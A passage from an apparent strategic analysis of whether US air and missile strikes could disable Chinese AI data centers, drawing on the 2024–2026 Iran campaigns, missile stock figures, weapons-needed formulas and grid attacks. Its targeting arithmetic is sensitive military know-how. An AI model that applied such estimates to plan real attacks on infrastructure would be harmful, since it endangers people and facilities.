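Even accurate results against fighters would not establish how detectable bombers are. The F-22 and F-35 have tail fins of about the size that reflects meter-long waves well. The B-2 and B-21 are much larger flying wings without tails. Their size and lack of tails should make them harder to detect at low frequencies than the fighters, but these differences alone don't establish how much harder. No country has yet flown a stealth bomber against a defense as large and modern as China's.

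Procurement decisions are weak evidence of how well stealth works against China's defenses. American officials with access to the secret data are still buying at least 100 B-21s, so they presumably expect stealth to remain useful. But a stealth bomber would be worth having even if it could enter only the less heavily defended parts of China's airspace, or could only launch missiles from closer than a B-52 can. China's continued spending on anti-stealth radars is even harder to interpret, because it would make sense whether the existing radars worked well or badly.

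The loss rate affects the survival of the fleet more than the success of a single raid. Nearly all of the bombs get delivered whether 99 or 95 percent of the bombers survive each sortie. But the United States has 19 B-2s. At the 40 sorties a week that Gunzinger and Penney estimated, it would lose one every two and a half weeks at a 1 percent loss rate and two every week at 5 percent.

### Arrival probabilities

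Arrival probability is a product:

arrival = (works as designed) × (survives the defenses) × (hits the target)

For modern guided weapons against a large building, the first and last are probably around 95 percent each, or 90 percent together, so most of the uncertainty is about survival. Jamming satellite navigation could lower accuracy, however.

Interception rates in recent wars have varied widely. According to figures published in August 2024 by Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Ukraine had by then shot down about 78 percent of Russia's Kh-101 and Kh-555 air-launched cruise missiles and half of its ship-launched Kalibr cruise missiles. It had stopped a quarter of the fast Kinzhal missiles and about 4 percent of the Iskander-M and similar North Korean ballistic missiles. Wartime claims like these tend to be too high, but some Russian missiles were aimed at undefended places,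 so the rate at well-defended sites could be higher than the average.

Opposing sides can give very different counts of how many missiles were shot down. When the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, the Pentagon said that Syria had shot down none, while Russia claimed that it had shot down 71. Satellite images of the wrecked targets fit the American account much better.

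Combining these figures with 90 percent for reliability and accuracy gives the following ranges. The row for bombers assumes that 90 to 99 percent of them reach the point where they release their bombs, because there is no comparable war to draw on.

| Weapon | Implied arrival probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile against an alert, layered defense | 20–45% | Ukraine's reported results |
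| Cruise missile against a surprised or ineffective defense | Up to 90% | The Pentagon's account of Syria |
| Ballistic or hypersonic missile | 70–85% | Ukraine's reported results |
| Bomb from a stealth bomber | 80–90% | Assumed bomber survival |

China's defenses could do better or worse than Ukraine's. China has far more fighters, radars and missile batteries, and more types of interceptor for use against fast missiles, so the 70–85 percent may be too high. But Ukraine has had years of practice, and its allies warn it of attacks, often from the moment Russian bombers take off. American forces would also be better than Russia's at jamming radars and attacking air defenses. It seems reasonable to assume that 20 to 45 percent of Tomahawks fired at a coastal hub after the first night would get through. The invented example in the first section, in which half the weapons arrived, would then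 somewhat overstate the attacker's success.

Averages are also a less reliable guide for bombers than for missiles, because few bombers would take part and each one's whole load arrives or fails together. In a salvo of 200 missiles, the share that gets through would usually be close to the average. But if five B-2s each have a 90 percent chance of reaching their release points, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does not. The targets assigned to that bomber would go unharmed unless another crew had bombs to spare.

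## What the strikes on Iran show about defended airspace

No country has tested China's air defenses in war. The closest recent evidence comes from Iran, which Israel and the United States attacked in four campaigns between October 2024 and late 2026. American B-2s took part in two of them.

### Israel's strikes of October 2024

On October 1, 2024, Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel, and dozens got through, according to VOA. Israel retaliated on October 26, targeting the factories that made such missiles and the air defenses that would protect Iran from a later attack.

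Israel said it used more than 100 aircraft, including F-15s and F-35s, against targets over 2,000 kilometers away. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the aircraft first attacked air defenses in Syria and Iraq, then launched ballistic missiles into Iran from those countries' airspace. Two more waves hit military sites and missile factories. Israel struck largely from stand-off range and reported losing no aircraft.

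Ravid (2024), in *Israel Strike Crippled Iran's Missile Production, Sources Say*, listed the main targets of Israel's strike on Iran as 12 mixers for solid rocket fuel, a drone factory and four installations of the S-300, a Russian long-range air defense missile. Officials quoted in TWZ's *Israeli Strikes Knocked Out All Of Iran's S-300 Air Defense Systems* said that none of Iran's S-300s, its best air defense system, still worked. Iran still had other air defense systems, which Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst quoted in RUSI's *Israel's strikes on Iran spark interest in air-launched ballistic missiles* (2024), described as "a huge variety".

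Iran played down the damage, but independent analysts thought it was serious. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Consequences of the IDF Strikes into Iran* estimated that replacing the fuel mixers, which Iran had to buy from China, could take at least a year. Kataeb's *Israel's October Airstrikes Crippled Iran's Missile Production Capabilities* cited an unnamed Israeli source who said that fuel output had fallen from enough for two missiles a day to enough for one a week, and would probably stay low for a year. Yet eight months later, Israeli leaders gave Iran's growing missile production as a reason to attack again, and the damage to Iran's air defenses turned out to matter more than the damage to its missile production.

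### Israel's June 2025 campaign

Israel attacked again on June 13, 2025, this time to cripple Iran's nuclear program as well as its missile forces. About 200 aircraft took part in the opening strikes, while drones launched from inside Iran hit air defenses and missile launchers. Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders and nuclear scientists in the first hours. Within days it claimed control of the air from western Iran to Tehran, and its aircraft were bombing the capital from overhead.

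The war lasted 12 days. Israel lost several drones but said it lost no crewed aircraft. It claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers, although Iran kept firing until the last morning. *Israel says 2024 attacks on Iran paved way for June conflict* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the Israeli military later credited the 2024 strikes with giving it the advantage.

### The B-2 attack on nuclear sites

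The United States joined the strikes on June 22, nine days after Israel's first attack. In that day's *Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*, General Dan Caine (2025), chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that seven B-2s flew 18 hours from the United States while other bombers headed west over the Pacific as decoys. The B-2s dropped fourteen 30,000-pound (13,600-kilogram) bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk missiles at a third site, near Isfahan.

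More than 125 aircraft took part, about 17 others for every B-2 that dropped bombs. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers to look for Iranian aircraft and missile batteries, and fired at possible batteries before they could shoot. Dozens of tankers refueled the force. Caine said he knew of no shots fired at the force and that Iran's missile crews appeared not to have seen it.

The B-2 strike on Iran is weaker evidence for stealth than it seems, because Israel had already been bombing the country for nine days. The B-2s may have escaped notice because their shape defeated the radars or because few radars were still working.

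Officials disagreed from the start about how much damage the strikes had done. Defense Secretary Hegseth said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear ambitions, as OPB's *Pentagon says Iranian nuclear capabilities are 'devastated' after U.S. strikes* (2025) reports. At the same briefing, Caine said that all three sites had suffered extremely severe damage but that a final assessment would take time. Within days, a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only a few months. The CIA director replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. The Pentagon later estimated a setback of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

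Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Rebuilding Fordow could take years, but Iran might make a bomb sooner if it had kept its enriched uranium and had centrifuges elsewhere. Inspectors could have settled some of this, but Iran suspended cooperation with their agency after the war. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), in FDD's Long War Journal, reported that Iran still had its highly enriched uranium in April 2026. The journal's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, has long favored a hard line on Iran, so it had little reason to understate American success.

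### The campaign that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel opened a much larger campaign on February 28, 2026. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, was meant to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to keep Iran from ever getting nuclear weapons. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026), the United States spent months beforehand moving thousands of troops and hundreds of fighters into the region.

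Cyber and space operations disrupted Iranian communications before the first wave. More than 100 aircraft then helped strike over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury*. By the ceasefire of April 7, the number of targets struck had passed 13,000.

Long-range bombers flew a small share of the campaign's missions. LatestLY's *US Iran war over 13,000 targets struck in Operation Epic Fury* quotes Caine as counting 62 bomber sorties among more than 10,000 missions. That is about 11 sorties a week by B-1s, B-2s and B-52s together, compared with the 40 a week that Gunzinger and Penney think the B-2s could fly alone. Commanders may not have needed more because hundreds of fighters were close by, but the campaign provides no evidence that the bomber force can sustain the higher rate.

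In the first 39 days, the United States lost 39 aircraft, more than half of them drones, and another 10 suffered damage, as Ellis-Jones (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized*, counted from open sources. Strikes resumed on a smaller scale within weeks of the ceasefire. By October 5, Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 aircraft lost or damaged, of which 49 were drones. The 32 crewed aircraft break down as follows:

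| Cause | Crewed aircraft lost or damaged |
|---|---|
| Iranian fire at aircraft in flight | 4 |
| Iranian attacks on air bases | 15 |
| Friendly fire | 3 |
| Deliberate destruction by American forces during rescue operations | 6 |
| Accidents and unclear causes | 4 |

Iran shot down two American fighters, an F-15E and an A-10, in the more than 13,000 sorties that Ellis-Jones reports, or about one for every 6,500 sorties. Many of those sorties never entered Iranian airspace, so the loss rate over Iran was higher, but still far below the 1 percent considered in the previous section.

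Iran did much more harm to aircraft on the ground. Its attacks damaged five tankers and an early-warning aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia in March, and nine combat aircraft at a base in Jordan in September. Eight of the nine soon returned to service. The Inspector General counted 12 damaged or destroyed tankers, while the Congressional Research Service lists seven, according to JNS's *Iran war cost $33 billion as of late June*.

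### How Iran's defenses came apart

Iran's air defenses began to collapse in 2024. Without the S-300s, Iran relied more on shorter-range batteries, which can protect a site but leave wide gaps between sites. Syria's government fell that December, and Israel then bombed what remained of Syria's air defenses. By June 2025, Israeli aircraft could fly most of the way to Iran without meeting serious opposition.

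Good intelligence let the attackers hit the people and command posts that coordinated Iran's air-defense batteries. In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's defense minister, its chief of staff and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards, and American forces claimed to have destroyed more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites. Batteries cut off from their commanders can still fire, but each has to find its own targets.

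Surprise kept Iran's defenders from preparing. Israel attacked in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. Nine days later, the United States sent bombers over the Pacific as decoys for its own attack. By February 2026 Iran could see the American buildup but did not know exactly when the attack would come.

The next step was suppression, which means keeping air defenses from working, whether or not the attacker destroys them. Electronic warfare aircraft jam radars, and other aircraft fire missiles that home in on radar signals. Crews may be killed if they leave their radars on, but they cannot detect aircraft with the radars off. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists three types of electronic warfare aircraft, and Caine said American forces had struck more than 1,500 air defense targets.

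Once the attackers could fly freely over Iran, the campaign became cheaper and more flexible. Aircraft could wait for targets to appear, and American forces hit more than 4,000 of them that way. Iran also had trouble shooting back, and its missile and drone attacks fell by more than 80 percent after the first four days, according to *Missiles Aren't Strategy* (Deptula and Matisek, 2026).

Even then, Iran's airspace was not entirely safe. Caine estimated that about 80 percent of the air defenses were destroyed, but FDD's Long War Journal says the rest could have included some of the most capable mobile systems. It adds that in early April, more than a month into the war, B-52s were still leaving their base in England with what looked like cruise missiles, which would be an expensive choice if ordinary bombs were enough. By August, the United States had lost at least 45 MQ-9s, which are slow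 drones without stealth, and Iran shot down at least two more drones in September. PressTV's *Iran's indigenous air defense systems rapidly replaced during war* (2026) reports an Iranian general's claim that crews had quickly repaired or replaced damaged systems. PressTV is state media, but the continuing drone losses make some recovery plausible.

### Iran and China compared

| Factor | Iran | China |
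|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.6 million square kilometers | 9.6 million square kilometers |
| Air defenses | Four S-300 installations before October 2024, plus many older or shorter-range systems | At least 434 known radar sites; modern long-range missiles in large but uncertain numbers |
| Fighters | Roughly 250 before the wars, mostly designs from the 1970s or earlier | Roughly 1,900, most of them far more modern |
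| Distance from American bases | A few hundred kilometers across the Gulf | About 650 km from Okinawa to the coast and 2,900 km from Guam, with inland hubs much farther |
| Ability to hit those bases | Damaged bases in eight countries | About 1,800 medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, with better targeting |
| Earlier attrition | Major strikes in October 2024 and June 2025 | None |

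A target's distance from the sea matters less than it might seem from the table. Fordow is roughly 550 kilometers from the Persian Gulf, about as far inland as parts of the Guizhou hub. The B-2s that struck Fordow flew about as far from Missouri as they would to reach China's inland hubs.

The fighters had a much shorter trip and could fly ahead of the B-2s all the way to the targets in Iran. In China, they would have to turn back before reaching any of the inland hubs, so B-2s heading there would fly the last part alone. The bombers would also have to get past China's fighters, whereas Iran's stayed on the ground in June 2025.

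U.S. intelligence estimated in November 2026 that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, about as many as China has in the classes that matter most for American bases. But China's missiles are more capable, and Deptula and Matisek describe a network of satellites and long-range radars that helps China find targets, including ships at sea. They also cite a 2024 Stimson Center estimate that repeated Chinese attacks could disrupt aerial tanker operations from bases in Japan for a month.

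### Whether penetration works against a stronger defender

The strikes on Iran support the view that American aircraft could get through China's defenses. Iran's defenses failed three times in under two years, and the attackers lost very few crewed aircraft over its territory. Iran apparently did not fire at all during the only American bomber raid of June 2025. An attack on AI data centers would also involve several dozen sites rather than 13,000 targets, so the attacker might need only a few hours of safe passage.

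Deptula, a retired general who is now dean of the Mitchell Institute, and Matisek, an Air Force pilot, object to studies of base attacks in which China keeps firing missiles and American forces only repair the damage. In a real war, they argue, American forces would attack the launchers, radars and command posts, and each successful attack would leave fewer incoming missiles to stop. Years of Russian attacks have not permanently closed a single air base in Ukraine.

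The usual reply is that the strikes worked against a weak defender, and after 2024 one that was already worn down. Israel's choices support this. It launched missiles from outside Iranian airspace while Iran still had its S-300s, and began flying over Tehran routinely only after those batteries were gone. Ukraine, starting with mostly Soviet-era missiles, has kept the much larger Russian air force from flying freely over its territory since 2022. American forces are much better than Russian ones at suppressing air defenses, so China might not be able to do the same to them, but the war in Ukraine does show that a large air force cannot count on breaking a defense that survives the first days.

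Deptula and Matisek accept that China is a harder opponent than Iran, and not only because it is larger, but they think their method would still work. That method is a long campaign against China's missile forces, some of which also carry nuclear weapons. A government that wanted only to stop an AI project would first have to fight for control of the air over eastern China.

The strikes on Iran are therefore better evidence that a surprise attack on China could work than that a long campaign could. Deception and secrecy helped the B-2s reach Iran, and both could help against China too. But Israel had already spent nine days weakening Iran's air defenses. Attackers would have their best chance of surprising China on the first night, when its defenses would still be intact.

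The vulnerability of air bases applies more directly to a war between the United States and China. According to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026), Iran hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states while under heavy attack itself. China would have better missiles and, at least at the start, an undamaged force to fire them. Moving aircraft around helps, and American commanders did disperse their forces during the Iran war, but the September attack in Jordan shows that a determined defender can still hit aircraft on the ground after months of being bombed.

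### Confirming damage from outside

Later reports have undercut the White House's claims in April 2026 that the campaign had destroyed more than 85 percent of Iran's defense industry and "razed" its missile arsenal. In May, the American commander in the region told Congress that Iran had about 10 percent of its missile, drone and naval industry left, according to the Department of War's *CENTCOM Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*. By July, satellite images showed Iran quickly rebuilding underground missile bases and production sites, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026). The estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 remaining missiles came from a November Wall Street Journal report, summarized in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. A former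 Pentagon official quoted there said that even 1,500 would be more than half of Iran's prewar stock.

Some of this is real recovery, since Iran has been assembling new missiles from parts it stored before the war. Some of it is probably error in the first count. FDD's Long War Journal noted in April that Caine's figures did not separate sites that American forces had destroyed from those they had damaged or only buried. Iran could dig out a tunnel with a collapsed entrance and find the missiles inside intact. The November estimate is also uncertain. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that such assessments can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

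Damage to a data center is easier to assess than damage to a tunnel full of missiles, because the data center stands above ground and satellites can photograph a collapsed roof or a burned hall. But satellites cannot show how many chips inside still work, or whether the owner has moved them elsewhere. As in the nuclear dispute, an attacker might know fairly well which halls it had wrecked but not how much time it had gained.

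## How many weapons a strike takes and how often it could be repeated

An attacker can estimate the size of a strike from three numbers:

weapons needed = sites × hits per site ÷ arrival probability

In an invented example, an attacker has to disable 30 sites, and each site takes 20 hits. The attacker needs 1,200 weapons if half of them arrive and 3,000 if only a fifth do. A first strike and four repeats would take 6,000 weapons, even if half arrived every time.

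Thirty sites is at the low end of the "several dozen" in the strike model described earlier. Twenty hits is a guess at how many a large campus with many buildings might require, and it is four times the figure in the first section's example. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Weapons needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| 60 sites instead of 30 | 2,400 |
| 5 hits per site instead of 20 | 300 |
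| Arrival probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 | About 670 |
| Arrival probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 3,000 |
| Four repeats after the first strike | 6,000 |

For a single strike, arrival probability probably matters most. The estimates for cruise missiles in the section on China's defenses ranged from 20 to 90 percent, which changes the number of weapons needed by a factor of four and a half. The attacker cannot measure the probability before the first night, and it will probably fall afterward. Each further drop of the same size adds more weapons than the last. A drop from 50 to 40 percent adds 300 weapons, while a drop from 30 to 20 percent adds 1,000. If surprise lets half the weapons through in the first strike but only a fifth get through in each of the four repeats, the five strikes take 13,200 weapons in total.

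The number of hits needed per site is almost as uncertain. A few Iranian drones put Amazon buildings out of service for more than half a year, but no one has attacked a giant AI campus. Most Chinese sites are also much smaller than the largest American ones. If five hits per site were enough, the United States would easily have enough weapons for the first strike.

### What the formula leaves out

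The formula gives an average, and an attacker who plans for the average will often fall short. If it launches 40 weapons at a site and each has an even chance of arriving, fewer than 20 will arrive about 44 percent of the time. The attacker needs to launch 48 to have a 90 percent chance that at least 20 arrive at any one site, which raises the total from 1,200 weapons to 1,440.

Even that assumes each weapon succeeds or fails independently. In practice, many fail together because they were on the same bomber, have the same software fault or depend on a satellite signal that the defender is jamming. Suppose that weapons travel in groups of 20, and that each group has a 50 percent chance of getting through intact and is otherwise lost entirely. The attacker would then need to send four groups, or 80 weapons, to each site for at least a 90 percent chance of disabling it, which comes to 2,400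 weapons in total.

If confirmation of hits comes late, the attacker must also use more weapons or wait longer between strikes. Twenty hits do the intended damage only if they land in 20 different places. If the attacker sends two weapons to each of the 600 places in the example, and half arrive, about 150 places will not be hit. If the attacker knows which ones, it can send two more weapons to each, or 300 in all. Otherwise it has to send another 1,200 for the same result, or wait for better information while the defender moves in more air defenses.

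Decoys can help either side. An attacker's decoys draw interceptors away from real weapons, but each takes up space on an aircraft or ship that a real weapon could use. A defender could hardly build a fake gigawatt campus, but it could hide which finished halls contain chips. If a quarter of the hits landed on empty halls, the attacker would need a third more weapons.

The formula also leaves out weapons fired at air defenses, which would come from the same stocks as those fired at data centers.

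### What the war with Iran left

The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimate them from public budget documents. For *Last Rounds?*, which CSIS published in April 2026, they added up deliveries since 2005, then subtracted 5 percent for training and testing, along with the missiles American forces had fired in earlier campaigns.

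| Weapon | Stock before the war | Fired at Iran | Left after the war | Recent yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | About 3,000 | More than 1,000 | About 2,000 | Around 200 |
| JASSM, all versions | 3,000–4,400 | About 1,100 | 1,900–3,300 | Around 500 |
| Dark Eagle and Conventional Prompt Strike | Not published | Not published | Not published | 6 or 7 |

*America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026) cites CSIS estimates that American ships and submarines fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the war, about a third of the stock. The Tomahawk figures before and after the war follow from these two estimates.

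Estimates of the JASSM stock differ more. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put it at about 3,500 in March, but CSIS's April figure was 4,400, according to Small Wars Journal. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2026) puts it below 3,000 before the war. The 1,100 missiles fired are a quarter of the highest estimate, while CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* says American forces used about a third. All these estimates appear to include the older, shorter-range JASSM. The missiles fired at Iran were mostly or entirely the extended-range version, so that version now makes up a smaller share of the stock.

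Reuters found that the United States had used "virtually all" of its stock of two ballistic missiles that the Army fires from the ground, ATACMS and the Precision Strike Missile, as Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) makes clear. ATACMS flies about 300 kilometers and its successor somewhat more than 500, so neither would contribute much to a strike on Chinese data centers. Some reports, such as Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*, make the shortage sound worse by repeating the finding as one about long-range precision missiles in general.

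The 1,200 weapons in the example are three-fifths of the remaining Tomahawks. At an arrival probability of 0.2, the first strike would take about as many Tomahawks as the United States had before the war. Five strikes would take 6,000 weapons, which is roughly all the Tomahawks and JASSMs combined, using the highest estimate and including deliveries expected in 2026. The United States could use fewer than that against the inland hubs, because JASSMs can reach them only if carried by a stealth bomber.

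Hypersonic missiles hardly change the total. With an arrival probability of 0.8, the attacker would need 750 for the 600 hits in the example. At six or seven a year, building that many would take more than a century. *Long-Range Strike*, a chapter from a Hoover Institution book, predicts that commanders will save these missiles for high-value targets in the near future. A government might put a leading AI lab's main campus in that category, but it could not do the same for 30 sites.

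The missiles also have to be aboard the ships that would launch them. According to *Last Rounds?*, a destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61 Tomahawks, and a guided missile submarine can carry up to 154. Without the submarines, it would take 20 to 120 destroyers and cruisers to carry 1,200 missiles. Ships cannot reload at sea, so any that had fired their missiles would have to return to port before joining a second strike.

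The Pentagon denies that the shortage limits what it can do. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, says the military has everything it needs (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026). But *US at risk of running out of missiles*, the article that carries his statement, also reports figures close to those from CSIS, which came from people familiar with the Pentagon's internal assessments. CSIS agrees that the remaining stocks are enough for any plausible fight with Iran, but it worries about a fight with China.

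### How fast factories can replace them

Before the war, the Navy and the other services bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year over a decade. Estimates of current output range from about 60 a year, one of two figures in the Gulf News article, to 207 deliveries in 2026, a figure Ynetnews attributes to CSIS. The manufacturer, Raytheon, plans to raise capacity to more than 1,000 a year, and its parent company signed a $22.9 billion contract in July.

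Missiles arrive years after Congress funds them. According to Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, the Pentagon takes several months to sign a contract once it has the money. The first missile arrives about three years after that, and the rest of the order arrives over most of another year. The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawks in its fiscal year 2027 budget, and the first should arrive in March 2030. CSIS expects the United States to have replaced the Tomahawks it fired at Iran by late 2030, though Axios cites a later estimate of early 2031.

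The JASSM stock should recover much sooner, but JASSMs are the least useful of these missiles against the inland hubs. The Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, and the factory already seems to be running at its maximum rate. In May, CSIS expected new deliveries to take several months to a year to replace the JASSMs fired at Iran.

Allies are also waiting for missiles. Japan has ordered 400 Tomahawks, Australia more than 200 and the Netherlands 175. Together these orders would take nearly four years to fill at 200 missiles a year. Washington has reportedly told Japan that its missiles may arrive late.

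An attacker could not buy missiles quickly enough, and this is a bigger obstacle than their price. *Long-Range Strike* puts the price of a new Tomahawk at about $1.9 million, so 1,200 would cost about $2.3 billion. That is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's typical figure for the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Even if most of the missiles failed to reach their targets, the attacker would probably destroy far more value than it spent.

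The Pentagon also lacks a plan for fixing the shortage. According to John, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in November that the Pentagon has no overall plan tying munitions production and funding to what its forces need, and no office with the authority to carry out such a plan. The Pentagon generally agreed with the GAO's recommendations.

Cheaper weapons could eventually change these numbers. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026). Even if only one in five arrived, they could score 2,000 hits. But low-cost weapons tend to have a shorter range or a smaller warhead. The LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian attack drone, costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 800 kilometers, so one launched from a ship 926 kilometers offshore would not reach the coast. It also carries only 40 pounds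 of explosives, compared with the JASSM's 1,000-pound payload, so an attacker would probably need many more hits to do the same damage.

### What a long campaign would take

In the first section's example, operators restored service in three months. At that pace, a first strike and four repeats, using 6,000 weapons in total, would keep the original 30 sites out of service for 15 months. If each outage lasted six months, closer to what happened in the Gulf, the same strikes would keep the sites out of service for 30 months.

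Neither estimate includes new sites. If the defender opens ten more sites between one attack and the next, the attacker has to hit 30 sites, then 40, 50, 60 and 70. At 40 weapons per site, the five attacks take 10,000 weapons instead of 6,000.

Repeat strikes might also be smaller than the first, because a few hits could undo months of repairs and some owners would probably abandon a damaged site. If each repeat took five hits per site instead of 20, and the defender opened no new sites, the whole campaign would need 2,400 weapons, still slightly more than the remaining Tomahawks.

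Once the stock is gone, production sets the pace:

sites disabled per year = yearly production × arrival probability ÷ hits per site

At today's output of 200 Tomahawks a year, the United States could disable five sites a year if each site took 20 hits and half the missiles arrived. If only a fifth arrived, it could disable two. At Raytheon's planned capacity of 1,000 a year, it could disable 25 sites at the higher arrival rate and ten at the lower. China reported 42 large clusters at the end of 2025 and has kept building since. A campaign using only Tomahawks could not keep up at today's output unless Chinese construction nearly stopped. It might keep up at the planned output, but only if many of the missiles got through and none went to allies or other targets.

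### Cheap bombs and scarce bombers

Missile stocks would matter less if stealth bombers dropped guided bombs, because the United States has plenty of them. A bomb with a satellite guidance kit costs less than $100,000, compared with $2.6 million for a JASSM cruise missile, according to *Last Rounds?*. Both deliver about the same payload with similar accuracy. CSIS warns that American forces may have to fall back on weapons with a range of less than 300 miles (about 480 kilometers), according to *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026).

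If each bomb has a 0.8 probability of arriving, the 600 hits in the example would take 750 bombs, which would cost at most $75 million. If each B-2 carries 16 bombs, the attacker needs 47 sorties. The B-2 fleet could fly that many in just over a week at the rate Gunzinger and Penney estimate. At the whole bomber force's actual pace in the 2026 war with Iran, the 47 sorties would take more than four weeks. Seven B-2s, the number that bombed Iran in June 2025, could drop 112 of these bombs in one night. About 90 would hit, which is enough to disable four sites.

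The limit is then the number of aircraft. The next table shows how many of its 19 B-2s the United States would lose, on average, at various loss rates.

| Share of bombers lost per sortie | One strike (47 sorties) | Five strikes (235 sorties) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Fewer than 1 | 2 |
| 5 percent | 2 | 12 |
| 10 percent | 5 | All 19 before the fifth strike |

At a 1 percent loss rate, bombers could sustain repeated strikes in a way that missiles could not. At 5 percent, the United States could finish the campaign but would lose most of its stealth bombers, which also carry nuclear weapons. No one outside government can say which rate is closer to the actual one.

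In Iran, American forces relied heavily on long-range missiles for the first few days, then switched to bombs as the air defenses collapsed. Even if every Tomahawk and JASSM fired had hit a different target, they would have accounted for only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets struck before the April ceasefire. Against China, the switch to bombs would come later, if at all. Cancian and Park (2026) returned to the subject in November in *Munition Inventories*. They doubt that the United States could gain the necessary control of the air over China, because Chinese defenses would take much longer to wear down, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). Without that control, only stealth bombers could carry short-range bombs inland at a tolerable risk, and missiles would have to hit the remaining targets.

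### Missiles for a war over Taiwan

A strike on data centers would use missiles that the United States might need for other targets in a war with China. Analysts have mostly studied that war as a fight over Taiwan. In a CSIS war game published in 2023, the United States used up its antiship cruise missiles within the first week in every run, according to an article in the newsletter The Knowledge. A second CSIS report from the same month concluded that some long-range precision munitions would probably run out in less than a week, as quoted in Fox Business' *US could quickly run out of munitions in conflict with China*. Both findings are dated because they reflect the stocks of the time, but in early 2026, before the war with Iran, Freymann and Halem still thought that American forces could empty their magazines within weeks.

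The missiles that ran out first in the war game were antiship missiles, which are no use against a data center. A navy without them would have to stop an invasion some other way, for instance by attacking ports and airfields on the mainland, and it would want Tomahawks and JASSMs for that. Fewer of those might then be left to strike data centers.

Bombers can also use up missiles quickly. *Long-Range Strike* calculates that a third of the American bomber force could launch about 800 missiles a day at an invasion fleet. At that rate, the JASSMs left after the war with Iran would last two and a half to four days. At the Mitchell Institute's lower estimate of sorties, they would last three to eight days.

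A strike on data centers would probably start a war in which the United States would need the same missiles. If it fired 1,200 Tomahawks at data centers, it would have about 800 left when China began attacking American bases, and many of the ships that had fired would be on their way to port. A commander in the Pacific would almost certainly prefer to use those 1,200 missiles on Chinese air bases and missile units. A president convinced that China was months from superintelligence might overrule the commander, because losing the AI race could seem worse than losing a war over Taiwan.

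It is hard to say how many missiles a president could safely use this way. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression* points out that the Pentagon's munitions "requirements" are only rough estimates of what it will need. Taiwan's defenders might defeat an invasion in a week, while a blockade could last for months but involve less shooting. The United States might therefore have more missiles to spare than the war games suggest. But Brookings also thinks the country should have larger stocks, and Cancian told Cohen and Bertrand that it would take one to four years to rebuild them and several more to expand them to the size needed. If the race to superintelligence reaches a crisis before 2030, the United States will have fewer Tomahawks than it had before the war with Iran.

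## Whether attacks on the power grid would keep data centers idle

A one-gigawatt AI campus draws about as much electricity as a large city. An attacker that cannot spare thousands of long-range missiles for data centers might attack their power supply instead. How long the data centers stayed idle would depend on how much supply the attack cut off, how fast engineers restored it, and who got the remaining electricity. Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Ukraine since 2022 all lost much of their electricity to air attacks.

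### Iraq in 1991

Before the Gulf War, Iraq had a modern power system concentrated in 19 generating stations. They could produce 9,500 megawatts, almost twice the country's peak demand. Griffith, an American officer who studied attacks on electricity for the Air Force's Air University, reports that American aircraft flew 215 sorties against this system, about 1 percent of their total. The attacks left less than 300 megawatts of generating capacity, about 3 percent of the original, and a quarter of the transmission capacity.

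Repairs were slow. In February 1991, a senior Iraqi engineer said that Baghdad would not have its full supply back for at least a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*. He claimed that the raids had destroyed all ten of the city's substations, which change the voltage of electricity and pass it on to users, but nobody confirmed this independently. A Harvard report described in Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016) estimated that 11 plants were total losses. Four months after the war, Iraq was generating 20 to 25 percent of its prewar capacity, which was enough for 40 to 50 percent of its prewar peak demand because it had so much spare capacity before the war. Iraq restored this much power under a trade embargo, but after the bombing of its plants had stopped.

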